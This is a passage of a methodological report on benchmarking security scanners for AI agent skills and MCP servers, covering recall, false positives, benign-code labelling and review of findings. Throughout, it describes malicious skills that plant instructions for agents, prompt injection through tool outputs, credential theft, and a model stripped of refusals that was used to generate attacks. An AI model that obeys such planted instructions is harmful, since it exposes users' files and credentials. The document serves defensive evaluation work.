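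A misleading name and an outdated package seem unlikely to produce the same evidence in a sandbox, so the scanner may have reacted to something that all these servers do when they start. Including a few harmless JavaScript servers in the same test would have shown whether they also score 60.7.

### Attacks made for the test

Evaluators can create malicious skills themselves. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) built 266 to test a scanner that reads skills without running them. They made 199 by inserting malicious code or instructions at various positions in real, harmless skills, wrote 50 from scratch, and added 17 for particular attacks, such as social engineering.

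Inserting an attack into an existing skill gives the evaluator a control, because the original skill lacks only the attack. If a scanner flags both versions, it hasn't detected the attack, and counting the flag as a hit would overstate recall.

An attack inserted into an existing skill is harder to disguise, because somebody else wrote the skill for another purpose. A real attacker can design the whole skill around the attack, so that a request for a password, for example, seems to belong there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that inserted attacks are less well disguised than a determined attacker's would be, so the scanner may perform worse against such an attacker than it did in their tests.

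Whoever writes the attacks also decides how many there will be of each type. The scanner's overall recall was 62%, but it varied widely.

| Type of attack | Skills | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code, such as data theft or hidden programs | 209 | 143 | 68% |
| Damage to or misuse of the user's system | 37 | 13 | 35% |
| Manipulation through language or trust | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Total | 266 | 166 | 62% |

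Nearly four fifths of the skills are in the group the scanner detects best. If the three groups had equal weight, recall would be 51%. The scanner also caught none of the 11 skills that delete files or otherwise damage the user's computer, because their commands look the same as those in an ordinary cleanup script. Catching all of them would barely have changed the overall score. I calculated the counts from the published detection rates.

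Another concern is whether an artificial attack works at all. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, addressed this by running every skill they generated. They defined 108 combinations of attack method, harmful behavior and hiding place, then produced skills for each one as follows:

1. They retrieved examples of real attacks, either from 3,026 malicious Python packages or from collections of prompt-injection texts.
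2. A language model modified to remove its refusals wrote a new malicious skill, using a popular harmless skill as camouflage. It also listed the behavior that would show the attack had worked, such as contacting a certain address.
3. A coding agent used the skill in a sandbox for up to six minutes, while monitoring software recorded files, processes and network connections.
4. The skill passed if the recording or the agent's answer matched at least one item on the list, or if a second language model, GPT-5.4-mini, was at least 70% confident that an expected behavior had occurred.
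5. After a failure, the first model received an explanation and tried again, up to three times.

Of 3,757 candidate skills, 3,214 passed. Two researchers then checked 300 of those that passed and agreed every time that the skill was malicious and correctly labeled. It is therefore unlikely that a large share of the labels are false, although the researchers did not check the candidates that failed.

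Malicious code usually passes if the monitoring software recorded a specific event. Attacks that consist only of instructions often leave no such trace, so Guo and colleagues relied on GPT-5.4-mini's judgment of the agent's answer. They also accepted a skill if the agent recognized the attack and refused to carry it out. A refusal is reasonable evidence that the skill contains malicious instructions, but not that the attack works.

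Using GPT-5.4-mini as the judge could favor two of the scanners, Cisco's Skill Scanner and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, because they ran on the same model. Attacks that the model would fail to recognize were less likely to enter the test. The effect may be small, since the judge was given the agent's answer while the scanners were given the skill. It didn't decide the ranking, as Sentry's scanner, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 98% of attacks through instructions, compared with 83% for Cisco's scanner and 75% for AI-Infra-Guard.

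Testing by execution also removes attacks that are difficult to trigger. About 95% of the code attacks passed, but only 76% of the attacks that used instructions and 62.5% of those in which the instructions were hidden, for example in invisible characters. Some of the rejected skills were presumably harmless. Others might have worked with another agent, after a longer wait, or on a computer with different software, and the benchmark can't show whether scanners would have caught those.

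### Attacks caught in the wild

Guo and colleagues also collected 703 malicious skills that attackers published on the ClawHub marketplace. They started from security blogs and incident reports, looked for other skills by the same accounts, and recovered deleted skills from the history of code repositories. Two researchers reviewed each skill before including it.

These skills are real but not very diverse. Two accounts published 569 of them (81%), and 607 contain instructions for the user or agent to install a malicious program presented as necessary. Scanners score very differently on these skills than on the full benchmark, which also includes the generated skills and 27 samples from scanners' own test suites.

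| Scanner | Recall, full benchmark (3,944) | Recall, wild skills only (703) |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with language model | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% |

VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, is one of the weakest scanners in the full test but beats AI-Infra-Guard on the wild skills. It caught 99.3% of the 609 wild skills that deliver malware, but only about 13 of the other 94, or 14% (own arithmetic).

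The way researchers find wild samples may also raise VirusTotal's detection rate. A collection that starts from published reports consists of attacks that somebody had already detected, plus other skills by the same attackers. Antivirus companies can read those reports too and add the malware to their databases, so a scan done months later may detect more than a scan on the day the skill appeared.

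Neither column measures VirusTotal's recall against attacks in general. The 87.9% mostly measures how well it detects a few campaigns, while the 21.6% depends on Guo and colleagues' decision to spread the generated skills roughly evenly over 108 combinations. Attackers don't spread their work so evenly. Recall for each type of attack is more useful, because readers can weight the types by what they expect to face. For wild samples, giving each campaign the same weight also makes sense, so that an attacker who uploads 300 similar skills doesn't determine the result. The later section on leakage covers how to find and remove such copies.

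### Estimating recall when the total is unknown

All of these methods measure recall on a chosen list. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities or malicious skills a real marketplace or repository contains, but there are ways to estimate the number.

One method is pooling, in which the evaluator runs several scanners on the same code, has reviewers judge all the findings, and treats the combined true findings as the full list. Hou and colleagues tested other scanners on the same 32 known vulnerabilities, which makes it possible to check how well pooling works. Semgrep, Snyk Code and MCPScan together found 20 of them, so an evaluator who had only those three scanners would believe there were 20 vulnerabilities in total.

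| Scanner | Found | Recall out of the pool of 20 | Recall out of all 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 8 | 40% | 25% |
| Snyk Code | 10 | 50% | 31% |
| MCPScan | 11 | 55% | 34% |

By my calculation from the published table, the ranking is right, but every score is 1.6 times too high because the pool doesn't contain the 12 vulnerabilities that all three scanners missed.

Pooling is also unfair to scanners that are tested later. According to the same table, MCP-BiFlow found all 20 vulnerabilities in the pool and ten more outside it. An evaluator who treated the pool as complete would count those ten as false alarms. A new scanner's findings need the same review as the old ones before anyone calculates its score.

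Another option is to review a random sample of the code that the scanner did not flag. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills. A scanner flags 200, and reviewers find that 120 are malicious. They then examine 500 of the 9,800 unflagged skills and find two more malicious ones. That suggests the scanner missed about 39 malicious skills, which gives a recall of 120 out of 159, or about 75%.

This method doesn't depend on other scanners, but the estimate is very uncertain when malicious skills are rare. With only two found in the sample, the number of missed skills could plausibly be from 5 to 141, so recall could be from 46% to 96% (own calculation). Reviewers can improve the estimate by examining a larger share of the riskier skills, such as those that run shell commands, and a smaller share of the rest, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

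Chen and colleagues' scan of 138,133 real skills shows how much work this can take. Their scanner flagged 2,414, and they inspected the highest-scoring ones, which were mostly legitimate security tools. That review provides some information about false alarms, but measuring recall would require a sample from the 135,719 skills that the scanner passed. If one in a thousand of those were malicious, the scanner would have missed about 136, and reviewers would have to read about 1,000 skills to find one (own arithmetic).

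Capture-recapture needs less reviewing. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later count the marked fish in a second catch. For vulnerabilities, the findings of two scanners take the place of the two catches.

Suppose scanner A makes 30 true findings and scanner B makes 20, with 10 vulnerabilities found by both. A found half of B's 20 vulnerabilities. If B's findings are a fair sample of all the vulnerabilities, A must have found about half of those too. Half of the total is 30, so the total is about 60. In general,

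N = (n<sub>A</sub> × n<sub>B</sub>) / m

where N is the estimated total, n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of true findings, and m is the number that both scanners found. Here that is 30 × 20 / 10 = 60. A's estimated recall is 50% and B's is 33%. Together they found 40 different vulnerabilities, so about 20 remain undiscovered. With numbers this small, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 40 to 77 for the total (own calculation).

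The calculation assumes that the scanners find vulnerabilities independently, so that A is as likely to find a vulnerability that B missed as one that B found. This is rarely true, since some vulnerabilities are easy for all scanners to find and others are hard.

Suppose there are 60 vulnerabilities, but 20 are so well hidden that neither scanner can find them. A's 30 findings and B's 20 are then all among the 40 easier ones. Even if the scanners work independently within that group, A will find about three quarters of B's 20, so they will share about 15 findings instead of 10. The estimated total falls to 30 × 20 / 15 = 40, which leaves out the 20 hidden vulnerabilities, and A's estimated recall rises to 75%, although its true recall is still 50%.

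The estimates can be far off, as Hou and colleagues' data show. There were 32 known vulnerabilities, so every pair of scanners should give an estimate near 32.

| Pair | True findings | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep and Snyk Code | 8 and 10 | 4 | 20 |
| Semgrep and MCPScan | 8 and 11 | 3 | 29 |
| Snyk Code and MCPScan | 10 and 11 | 2 | 55 |

I counted the hits and calculated the estimates from the published table. Comparing Semgrep with Snyk Code gives an estimated total number of vulnerabilities that is much too low. All four vulnerabilities that both scanners found involve file access, so they seem to be good at finding the same kind. Comparing Snyk Code with MCPScan makes the estimated total too high and their estimated recall too low, because they overlap less than independent scanners would. All of MCPScan's hits were command or code execution, but only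 four of Snyk Code's ten were. The overlaps are only two to four vulnerabilities, so chance could also explain much of the difference.

Two scanners that work in similar ways are therefore a poor choice for this method, and the recall estimated from them is best read as an upper limit. A review by people who haven't seen the scanner's output would be a better second "catch", since reviewers are less likely to miss the vulnerabilities the scanner misses.

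## Building the collection of benign code

To measure a scanner's false positive rate, an evaluator needs code that the scanner shouldn't flag. Such code is plentiful but hard to verify, because no single test can prove that a server has no vulnerabilities the way a working exploit can prove that it has one. In practice, "benign" means that somebody looked for certain problems and didn't find them, so the label's reliability depends on how well they looked.

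### Two shortcuts and the errors they cause

The easiest method is to label a skill benign if no scanner has flagged it, but this distorts the measured false positive rate. It excludes harmless skills that scanners wrongly flag, which makes the rate too low. It also includes malicious skills that the scanners missed. If a better scanner catches them, the evaluator counts them as false alarms, which makes that scanner's false positive rate too high.

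Suppose a marketplace has 9,900 benign skills and 100 malicious ones. An old scanner flags 1,485 of the benign skills and 60 of the malicious ones. The evaluator labels the other 8,455 skills benign, although 40 of them are malicious, and uses them to test two new scanners. Each new scanner flags 30 of those 40 malicious skills. Across the marketplace, two thirds of each new scanner's false alarms are on skills that the old scanner also flagged.

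| New scanner | Real false alarms | True rate | Counted in the test | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 990 of 9,900 | 10% | 330 + 30 of 8,455 | 4.3% |
| Precise | 9 of 9,900 | 0.09% | 3 + 30 of 8,455 | 0.39% |

The noisy scanner looks less than half as bad as it is, and the precise one looks four times worse. The old scanner would have a false positive rate of 0% on these skills, because every skill it flagged has been removed.

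Real scanners can miss far more than 40%. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, the SkillSpector scanner, run without its language model, flagged none of the 839 malicious skills and three of the 545 benign ones in the sources kept for testing. An evaluator who labelled every unflagged skill benign would collect 1,381 skills, 61% of them malicious (own arithmetic).

The other shortcut is to call code benign if it has no CVE, but code often lacks a CVE only because nobody has examined it or reported what they found. Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 repositories of MCP servers and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. If a benchmark had used this shortcut to label those repositories before the scan, a scanner that found the same vulnerabilities would have received 106 false positives. This error makes the measured false positive rate too high, especially for the scanners with the best recall.

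For vulnerabilities like these, the error may be small in a random sample, since 106 is one for every 376 repositories (own arithmetic). The 106 is probably an undercount, because the scan covered only three types of vulnerability and two language families. The error is much larger for common weaknesses that rarely get a CVE. Kapner and colleagues found unpinned packages in about a tenth of the agent setups they collected. If an evaluator labeled all those setups benign, a scanner that correctly reported every unpinned package would have a false positive rate of about 10%.

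The lack of a CVE is also very weak evidence that a skill isn't malicious, because a marketplace can delete a malicious skill without anyone requesting a CVE for it.

### Deciding which benign labels to accept

*MaliciousSkillBench* has an explicit rule for benign evidence. Wang and colleagues collected 48,217 benign candidates from public datasets and admitted a record to their main pool only if it met all of these conditions:

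- The record contains the text of an actual skill, not just a database entry about one.
- The source presents the skill as benign, and not merely as "uncertain" or "vulnerable".
- The evidence for the label is strong or moderate.
- The record can be traced to a fixed version of its source.

Only 2,251 raw records qualified, or 4.7% (own arithmetic). The other 45,966 went into an auxiliary pool that doesn't count toward the scores. The pool includes skills that a marketplace had not flagged and skills that a scanner had passed. Such labels are called silver labels because an automated tool assigned them and no stronger evidence confirmed them. A scanner's "malicious" verdict likewise isn't enough to put a skill in the malicious collection.

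Removing exact copies left 2,238 skills. Wang and colleagues then looked for texts with contradictory labels and found 34. One was a spreadsheet skill whose text appeared four times in a collection called AgentTrap, twice as a benign test case and twice as a malicious one. The labels may have described the whole test situation, including the files around the skill, while the benchmark kept only the skill's text. Wang and colleagues removed all 34 texts instead of deciding which labels were right. The main pool lost three skills, leaving 2,235.

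The pool is more trustworthy than the 48,217 candidates, but also much narrower. SkillTrustBench supplied 1,643 of the skills, or 74% (own arithmetic), the ATR Skill Security Benchmark supplied 455, and three other collections supplied the remaining 137. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they favored confident labels over a realistic balance. They also depend on each source's judgment of which skills are benign. For example, they don't explain how the makers of the ATR collection decided this, and the ATR records they show as examples have only moderate evidence, which came from reading the text without running anything.

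### Generated skills and SkillFortify's zero

Evaluators can be most certain of a label when they generate the code themselves. They write templates for harmless functions, have a program fill in names and details, and know the results are benign because nobody put anything harmful into them.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, published in March 2026, uses this method to test SkillFortify. The 270 benign items are 90 skills for Claude Code, 90 MCP server configurations and 90 skills for OpenClaw, another agent framework. They do ordinary jobs such as managing files, connecting to web services and formatting data. An item counted as a false positive if SkillFortify reported any finding of medium severity or above, and there were no false positives among the 270.

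The author warns against reading too much into the zero, which he attributes to the reporting threshold and to his having generated the benign items to contain no malicious behavior. He writes that a harder test would use skills from real installations, where legitimate code routinely starts interpreters and connects to the network.

He also explains that the zero doesn't follow from the paper's mathematical proof. The proof concerns what the analysis can miss within its model of a skill. To avoid missing anything, such an analysis allows for behavior that may never happen, which should lead to more false alarms. Another passage in the paper contradicts this by claiming the proof guarantees that every finding is a real violation. His explanation is sounder, and an outside test supports it.

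In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published results for SkillFortify on 545 benign skills from the sources they had kept for testing. It flagged 272 of them, a false positive rate of 49.9%. All 272 were among the 455 skills from the ATR collection. It flagged none of the other 90, which came from SkillFortify's own benchmark (my calculation). Readers can also calculate the rate for the remaining sources from the published totals for the whole benign pool.

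| Source of the benign skills | Skills | Flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillFortify's own benchmark | 90 | 0 | 0% |
| ATR Skill Security Benchmark | 455 | 272 | 59.8% |
| Three other sources, mostly SkillTrustBench | 1,690 | 735 | 43.5% |
| All | 2,235 | 1,007 | 45.1% |

The outside test therefore reproduced SkillFortify's perfect result on SkillFortify's own skills but got a very different result on skills from everywhere else. The scanner also flagged more than two fifths of the skills from the other sources (own arithmetic), so the high rate isn't peculiar to the ATR collection.

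SkillFortify's own test covered three formats, while Wang and colleagues tested only skills and gave the scanner only the main instruction file of each. This difference probably doesn't explain the gap, because SkillFortify finds attacks by matching patterns, and less text gives it fewer chances to match one. The 90 generated skills also passed under the same restriction.

The severity threshold doesn't explain the gap between the two tests either, because both counted findings of medium severity or above, at least according to the current version of SkillFortify's paper. When Wang and colleagues counted only findings of high severity or above, the rate on the whole benign pool fell just from 45.1% to 45.0%.

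Some of the 272 flagged ATR skills could have the wrong label, since a few mistakes are likely in any collection of this size. But for the actual false positive rate on that collection to be as low as 5%, about 262 of its 455 "benign" skills would have to be malicious (own arithmetic), so more than half of the labels would be wrong.

Generated skills are still useful for checking that a scanner raises no alarms on code with nothing suspicious in it, and developers can rerun them after every change to the rules. A false alarm on such a skill is almost certainly a bug. But the absence of false alarms on these skills is little evidence of how the scanner will perform on real code, and adding easy skills to a test lowers the overall false-alarm rate. Without SkillFortify's own 90 skills, its false-alarm rate in the outside test would have been 59.8% instead of 49.9%.

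### Auditing real code

Real code needs a review, and reviewers need to know what they are looking for. Sun and colleagues' benign collection shows how this can work:

1. They defined a threat model. The attacker can influence text that an agent reads, but can't call the server directly. The server is vulnerable if this text can cause command injection, path traversal or server-side request forgery through one of its tools.
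2. They searched GitHub for MCP servers, which produced 47,647 repositories. Removing client programs, development kits, documentation, copies and unsupported languages left the 39,884 that they also scanned for new vulnerabilities.
3. They chose 130 servers with a similar mix of programming languages and a similar range of tool counts to their 130 vulnerable servers.
4. Two security experts audited each server independently. Where they disagreed, they examined the server again together.

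Matching the two collections in step 3 removes some misleading clues. If the vulnerable servers were large and the benign ones small, a scanner that raised an alert for every thousand lines of code would appear to tell them apart without checking for vulnerabilities. The same could happen if most of the vulnerable servers were in TypeScript and most of the benign ones in Python.

Matching servers on language and tool count doesn't account for what the tools can do. A server with ten tools for looking up the weather is much easier for a scanner to pass than one with ten tools for managing files. The benign collection does contain some powerful tools, since Sun and colleagues attribute many of the other scanners' false alarms to them. Matching on capability as well would have made the comparison even fairer. An evaluator can also check for leftover clues by testing how well size and formatting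 alone predict the labels.

An audit of this kind shows only that the experts found no exploitable vulnerability of the relevant types. The threat model leaves out authentication and configuration, so a server could pass with a leaked password or no login check. If a scanner correctly reported such a problem, the test would count it as a false positive. This could affect the result for MCPSafetyScanner, which looks for several kinds of attack and flagged 56 of the 130 benign servers. Sun and colleagues attribute its false alarms to treating ordinary file or process access as a sign of compromise. Checking the 56 reports against a broader threat model would show whether any were correct.

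VIPER-MCP, their own system, flagged none of the 130 benign servers. With a sample that small, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.8% (own calculation). The result is also not fully independent, because the benign servers came from the same 39,884 repositories that VIPER-MCP scanned for new vulnerabilities. A server where it had confirmed an exploit belonged in the vulnerable collection, so the benign collection would mostly have come from servers where it had found nothing. A low rate is plausible for a system that must demonstrate an attack before reporting it, but a sample from repositories it had never scanned would be better evidence.

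### Patched versions of vulnerable code

For a more exact match, the evaluator can use the same program before and after a repair:

1. Find the commit that fixed a known vulnerability.
2. Check out the versions immediately before and after it.
3. Confirm that the original attack works on the first version and fails on the second, and try a few variations.
4. Label the second version benign for that vulnerability only.

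The restriction in step 4 matters because the rest of the program may contain other mistakes. In *SASTBENCH*, Feiglin and Dar (2026) criticize an older dataset, D2A, for treating every finding that survives a repair as a false positive. Some of those findings could be real vulnerabilities unrelated to the repair. They also warn that a patch may be incomplete or introduce new bugs, as with the Markdownify repair in the previous section.

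Running a scanner on code before and after a patch tests whether it recognizes the repair. Suppose a scanner flags the relevant line in 45 of 50 vulnerable programs and in 40 of the 50 repaired versions. Its recall is 90%, but if it also flagged those same 40 programs before the repair, it stopped flagging only five after they were fixed, so its results mostly don't depend on the checks that make the code safe.

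The 40 false alarms don't mean that the scanner would flag 80% of ordinary code. Every patched program had a vulnerability, and most still call the dangerous function, whereas many ordinary programs never call one. Scanners that match patterns therefore usually have a higher false positive rate on patched code than on code in general. A language model's rate could instead be lower on patched code, because a conspicuous new safety check may be a hint that somebody has fixed the problem.

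### Hard negatives

Evaluators can also look for code that is likely to cause false alarms. One method is to start from a list of features that scanners treat as suspicious and find a legitimate reason for code to have each one.

| Suspicious feature | Legitimate example |
|---|---|
| Runs any command it receives | A shell tool for a coding assistant |
| Contains attack code or malware signatures | A skill for authorized security testing |
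| Reads passwords or access keys | A helper for logging in to a cloud service |
| Uploads local files | A backup tool |

Reviewers then check that each program does everything in its description and nothing else. A backup tool that uploads files to the user's own account is benign unless it also sends a copy to its developer. Under Sun and colleagues' rule, a shell tool can be benign because running commands is its purpose, but another tool on the same server may still have a real injection vulnerability. Reviewers therefore have to read the whole program, not only the part that looks suspicious.

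Whether offensive security tools count as benign also depends on policy. A security team may want a skill that generates attacks, while a company may want to keep the same skill off its employees' computers. *MaliciousSkillBench* puts harmful or dual-use records in a separate category, outside both the malicious and the benign collections. If a benchmark includes such tools as benign, its documentation should state this so that readers with a stricter policy can leave them out.

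These examples are easy to find because scanners have already flagged many of them. One source is the 31 "benign true positives" in ramimac.me's benchmark, if a person confirms the AI agent's labels. Another is the legitimate security tools among the highest-scoring skills in Chen and colleagues' scan.

Feiglin and Dar automated this search to build a benchmark that tests how well AI agents sort true findings from false ones. The benchmark covers ordinary software, not agent code. They ran the free edition of Semgrep on the pre-fix versions of repositories with a known CVE. They kept findings of a different type from the CVE and discarded any in the same function as a known vulnerability. This gave them 2,438 hard negatives to set against 299 real vulnerabilities. Each hard negative is one or more findings of the same type in the same version of a repository.

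Nobody reviewed the hard negatives individually, and Feiglin and Dar describe them only as approximate false positives. They cite a report in which 91% of 2,166 findings from such scanners were noise. If 9% of their hard negatives were real vulnerabilities, there would be about 219 of them (own arithmetic), not far below the number of confirmed vulnerabilities. Their filtering should have reduced this number, but it can't have removed vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.

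Vulnerabilities mislabeled as negatives distort measured precision more than the measured false positive rate. The best agent in the tests, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 17% and a false positive rate of 35%. If 219 of the negatives were actually vulnerabilities, and the agent detected them as often as the confirmed ones, its precision would be 29% and its false positive rate 33% (own arithmetic). Precision changes more because 219 is a large addition to the 299 positives but a small share of the 2,438 negatives.

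Choosing hard negatives with a scanner also introduces a bias against that scanner. Semgrep flagged every one of these items, so with the same settings its false positive rate on them would be 100%. Scanners with similar rules would look worse than they are. Using several different scanners to find candidates, and adding some that people chose for the code's purpose, makes the collection fairer. Even then, it can only measure how well a scanner distinguishes powerful code from dangerous code. It can't predict how many alarms the scanner will raise in a marketplace, because the items aren't a representative sample of one.

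### Random samples

To make that prediction, the evaluator needs a random sample of whatever the scanner will be used on. The evaluator first gets a complete list of the marketplace's skills or the company's repositories, then removes exact copies or at least decides how to count them. A program then draws the sample, because people tend to choose code that is well known or easy to run.

Reviewing the whole sample is slow, and estimating a scanner's false positive rate doesn't always require it. Suppose a scanner flags 60 of 1,000 randomly chosen skills, and reviewers find that 55 are benign and five are malicious. If all 940 unflagged skills are benign, the false positive rate is 55 out of 995, or 5.5%. If 20 of them are malicious, it is 55 out of 975, or 5.6%. The reviewers can get a good estimate by reading 60 skills instead of 1,000, but they need to review the new findings of each additional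 scanner they test.

Counting every unflagged skill as benign works only when the problem is rare. If the scanner were checking for excessive permissions and 300 of the 940 unflagged skills had them, the false positive rate would be 55 out of 695, or 7.9%. For common weaknesses, reviewers should also check a sample of the unflagged skills.

A random sample will contain few hard negatives. If one skill in 50 is a security tool, a sample of 1,000 will have only about 20. Feiglin and Dar make a related point about tests on whole codebases, where most benign code is so easy to dismiss that a system can look better than it is. But a sample meant to predict the number of false alarms should include easy code in its natural proportion.

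The weighting of the sample also has to match the question. A marketplace that scans every new upload should weight all skills equally, but a user who wants to know how often installing a skill will trigger a false alarm should give popular skills more weight.

### Combining confident labels with realistic code

Methods that give more certain labels tend to produce less realistic collections. Generated skills are almost certainly benign, but they are easy for scanners to pass. Experts can carefully audit 130 servers but not tens of thousands, and simple servers are easier to clear than complicated ones. The auxiliary pool in *MaliciousSkillBench* is about 20 times larger than the main pool and contains a lot of ordinary marketplace material, but nobody knows how many malicious skills are in it.

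An evaluator can get some of the benefits of both a random sample and extra hard negatives by combining them, but needs to keep the two groups separate when calculating the results. Suppose reviewers sort a random sample using a written rule that doesn't depend on the scanner being tested, and find that 5% of a marketplace's benign skills are hard negatives. They then audit 200 hard negatives and 200 ordinary skills.

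| Type of benign skill | Audited | Flagged | False positive rate | Share of benign skills in the marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard negative | 200 | 120 | 60% | 5% |
| Ordinary | 200 | 4 | 2% | 95% |

The scanner wrongly flags 60% of the benign security-related skills and 2% of the ordinary ones. Weighting each rate by its share of the marketplace gives a false positive rate of 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 2% = 4.9%. Pooling the 400 skills gives 31%, because half of them are security-related, and that figure describes neither the marketplace nor either type of skill. The separate rates are also useful because they show that the scanner does well on ordinary skills but would be a nuisance to a team that works with security tools.

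The weighted rate depends on the estimated share of hard negatives. If they made up 10% of the benign skills instead of 5%, the rate would rise to 7.8%. The random sample has to be large enough to estimate this share well, even if reviewers read most of its skills only briefly. The weighted rate should exclude patched and generated code, since neither is a sample of what the marketplace contains. An evaluator can report results for both alongside it.

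The collection should also record who or what judged each item benign, and on what evidence. Readers can then recalculate the false positive rate using only the items with the strongest labels. If the rate changes a lot, either some of the weaker labels are wrong or the code with strong labels is less likely to trigger false alarms. A second review of the flagged items with weak labels can show which.

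Some items will remain undecided even after two experts discuss them. Dropping these items makes the labels more certain but removes some of the hardest cases. Suppose the experts couldn't agree on 20 of the 200 hard negatives, and the scanner flagged 18 of those. The false positive rate on hard negatives is 120 out of 200, or 60%, if the evaluator counts all 20 as benign, and 102 out of 180, or 57%, if they are left out. Publishing both figures shows how much the disputed cases affect the rate.

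## Deciding whether a finding is true

Labels can't show whether every finding is true. In the RealVuln test, for example, more than 740 of Kolega.Dev's findings matched no label, and code sampled from a marketplace usually has no labels. Someone then has to judge whether each unmatched finding is true. The resulting precision depends on how much proof that person asks for and what they know about the scanner.

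### Four levels of evidence

An evaluator can accept a finding on any of four grounds. For the log tool in the first section, they would look like this:

| Evidence | For the log tool | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern is present | The code calls `subprocess.run` with `shell=True` | Whether an outsider can influence the command |
| Untrusted data reaches the sink | `path` reaches the command without a check | Whether something else blocks the attack |
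| An exploit works | A crafted file name makes the tool create a harmless marker file | Whether the tool is supposed to allow this |
| The maintainer confirms | The developer accepts the report and fixes the code | Whether the fix is complete |

Requiring more evidence to count a finding as true usually lowers precision. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, measured this on a single set of findings. Their system, MCPSEC, reads only the descriptions of MCP tools and predicts which tools would pass an attacker's text to the language model, such as hidden instructions in a web page. It flagged 143 of 177 tools from 20 popular servers, and reviewers then judged those 143 with increasing amounts of evidence.

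| Evidence | Tools accepted | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only: the predicted attack is plausible | 122 | 85.3% |
| Source code: the attack is still plausible | 105 | 73.4% |
| Test run: usable outside text reaches the model | 104 | 72.7% |
| Controlled attack confirms the vulnerability | 94 | 65.7% |

The scanner's precision is therefore 85% or 66%, depending on the standard (the 122 and the 65.7% are this report's own calculations). The lower figure is a minimum because the team attempted attacks only where it could do so safely and ethically. The other 49 tools are unconfirmed but not necessarily false alarms.

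The two middle rows don't contain the same tools, even though their counts are almost equal. Of the 105 tools that looked vulnerable in the source code, nine returned no outside data in the test run. Of the 35 that looked safe, 25 returned something, although only metadata or text that the caller supplied. Running the code can therefore overturn a verdict in either direction.

Even the last row doesn't require a language model to obey the injected instructions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count a tool as vulnerable if the dangerous data flow exists, because an attack's success also depends on the model and the attack's wording. That makes sense for judging a server, since its flaw remains when the user switches models.

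### An unchecked data flow or a working attack

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) uses the second level of evidence. Its scanner, MCPInspect, runs Semgrep on an MCP server and checks whether the dangerous code is inside one of the server's tools. It flagged 377 servers from the registry mcp.so. Li and Gao randomly chose 41 of these and counted a detection as true if a tool parameter flowed directly into the dangerous function without validation. Four were false positives, which gives a precision of 90% (37 of 41). With a sample this small, the true precision could be anywhere from about 77% to 96% (own calculation).

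One confirmed case is a charting server that passes an argument to Python's `eval`, which runs whatever code it receives. That is strong evidence of a vulnerability, but a tool whose purpose is to run code would also meet the standard, because its input reaches the same function unchecked. Sun and colleagues' rule would exclude such a tool. Li and Gao say the servers their scanner flagged contain exploitable vulnerabilities, but they didn't exploit any when checking its precision.

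Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, required an observable effect. Their system looks for MCP tools that an attacker can use to read files outside the tool's proper scope. It infers which files the tool needs, plants a fake credential somewhere else, and runs three tests:

1. Without a sandbox, the harmful request must return the fake credential.
2. Inside a sandbox that allows only the necessary files, an ordinary request must still work.
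3. Inside the same sandbox, the harmful request must not return the credential.

The ordinary request is a useful control because a sandbox that blocked everything would also stop the attack. The system confirmed 150 cases this way. In 136 of them, the exact text of the fake credential appeared in the response. The system confirmed the other 14 from different evidence, such as a changed file.

Dividing the 150 confirmed cases by the 10,304 findings from the system's earlier, static stage gives 1.5%, which isn't the scanner's precision. A static finding is a place in the code, while a confirmed case is a combination of a tool and a sandbox policy, and one flawed helper function can affect several tools. The team also tested only selected candidates, so most of the static findings never had a chance to be confirmed.

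In a separate check of 297 hand-labelled findings, the system had a precision of 95.3% in recognizing path checks that an attacker can bypass. This measures how well the system classifies code. The share of its static findings that would let an attacker read a secret file is still unknown.

Applying the exploit standard to MCPInspect's 41 servers would probably remove some of the 37 true positives, but it could also reclassify some of the four false positives as true. Li and Gao accept only flows with no validation, while 38 of the attacks Huang and colleagues confirmed got past an existing check.

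A failed attack doesn't prove that a finding is false, and the same is true of VIPER-MCP's exploit confirmation. An evaluator who counts every unconfirmed finding as false is partly measuring the quality of the attack generator.

Waiting for maintainers to confirm findings has a similar problem, because many never answer. Li and Gao couldn't find public contact details for several server owners, and mcp.so didn't reply to their report. Counting CVEs would also miss some confirmed cases. Huang and colleagues reported a problem in the Memory MCP Server that the maintainers fixed without requesting a CVE.

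### A procedure for reviewing findings

Whatever level of evidence the evaluator chooses, reviewers need to apply it consistently and without favoring a particular scanner. A sound procedure has seven steps:

1. Write a rubric before anyone reviews the findings. It states the required evidence, the attacker's abilities and what counts as an adequate check, with examples for each type of vulnerability.
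2. Draw a random sample of findings from every scanner in the comparison and shuffle them.
3. Rewrite each finding in a neutral form that gives only the place in the code and the alleged problem. Remove the scanner's name, version, rule number, severity and confidence. Mix in a few known vulnerabilities and known false alarms to check the reviewers.
4. Have two reviewers judge each finding independently as true, false or undecidable, and write down their reasons.
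5. Calculate how often they agree before they discuss anything.
6. Ask a third reviewer to decide the remaining disagreements, without saying who gave which verdict.
7. Lock the verdicts, then reveal which scanner and version produced each finding.

The version needs to be hidden because developers hope their latest changes have helped. Changing a verdict after step 7 undoes the blinding, as a later section discusses.

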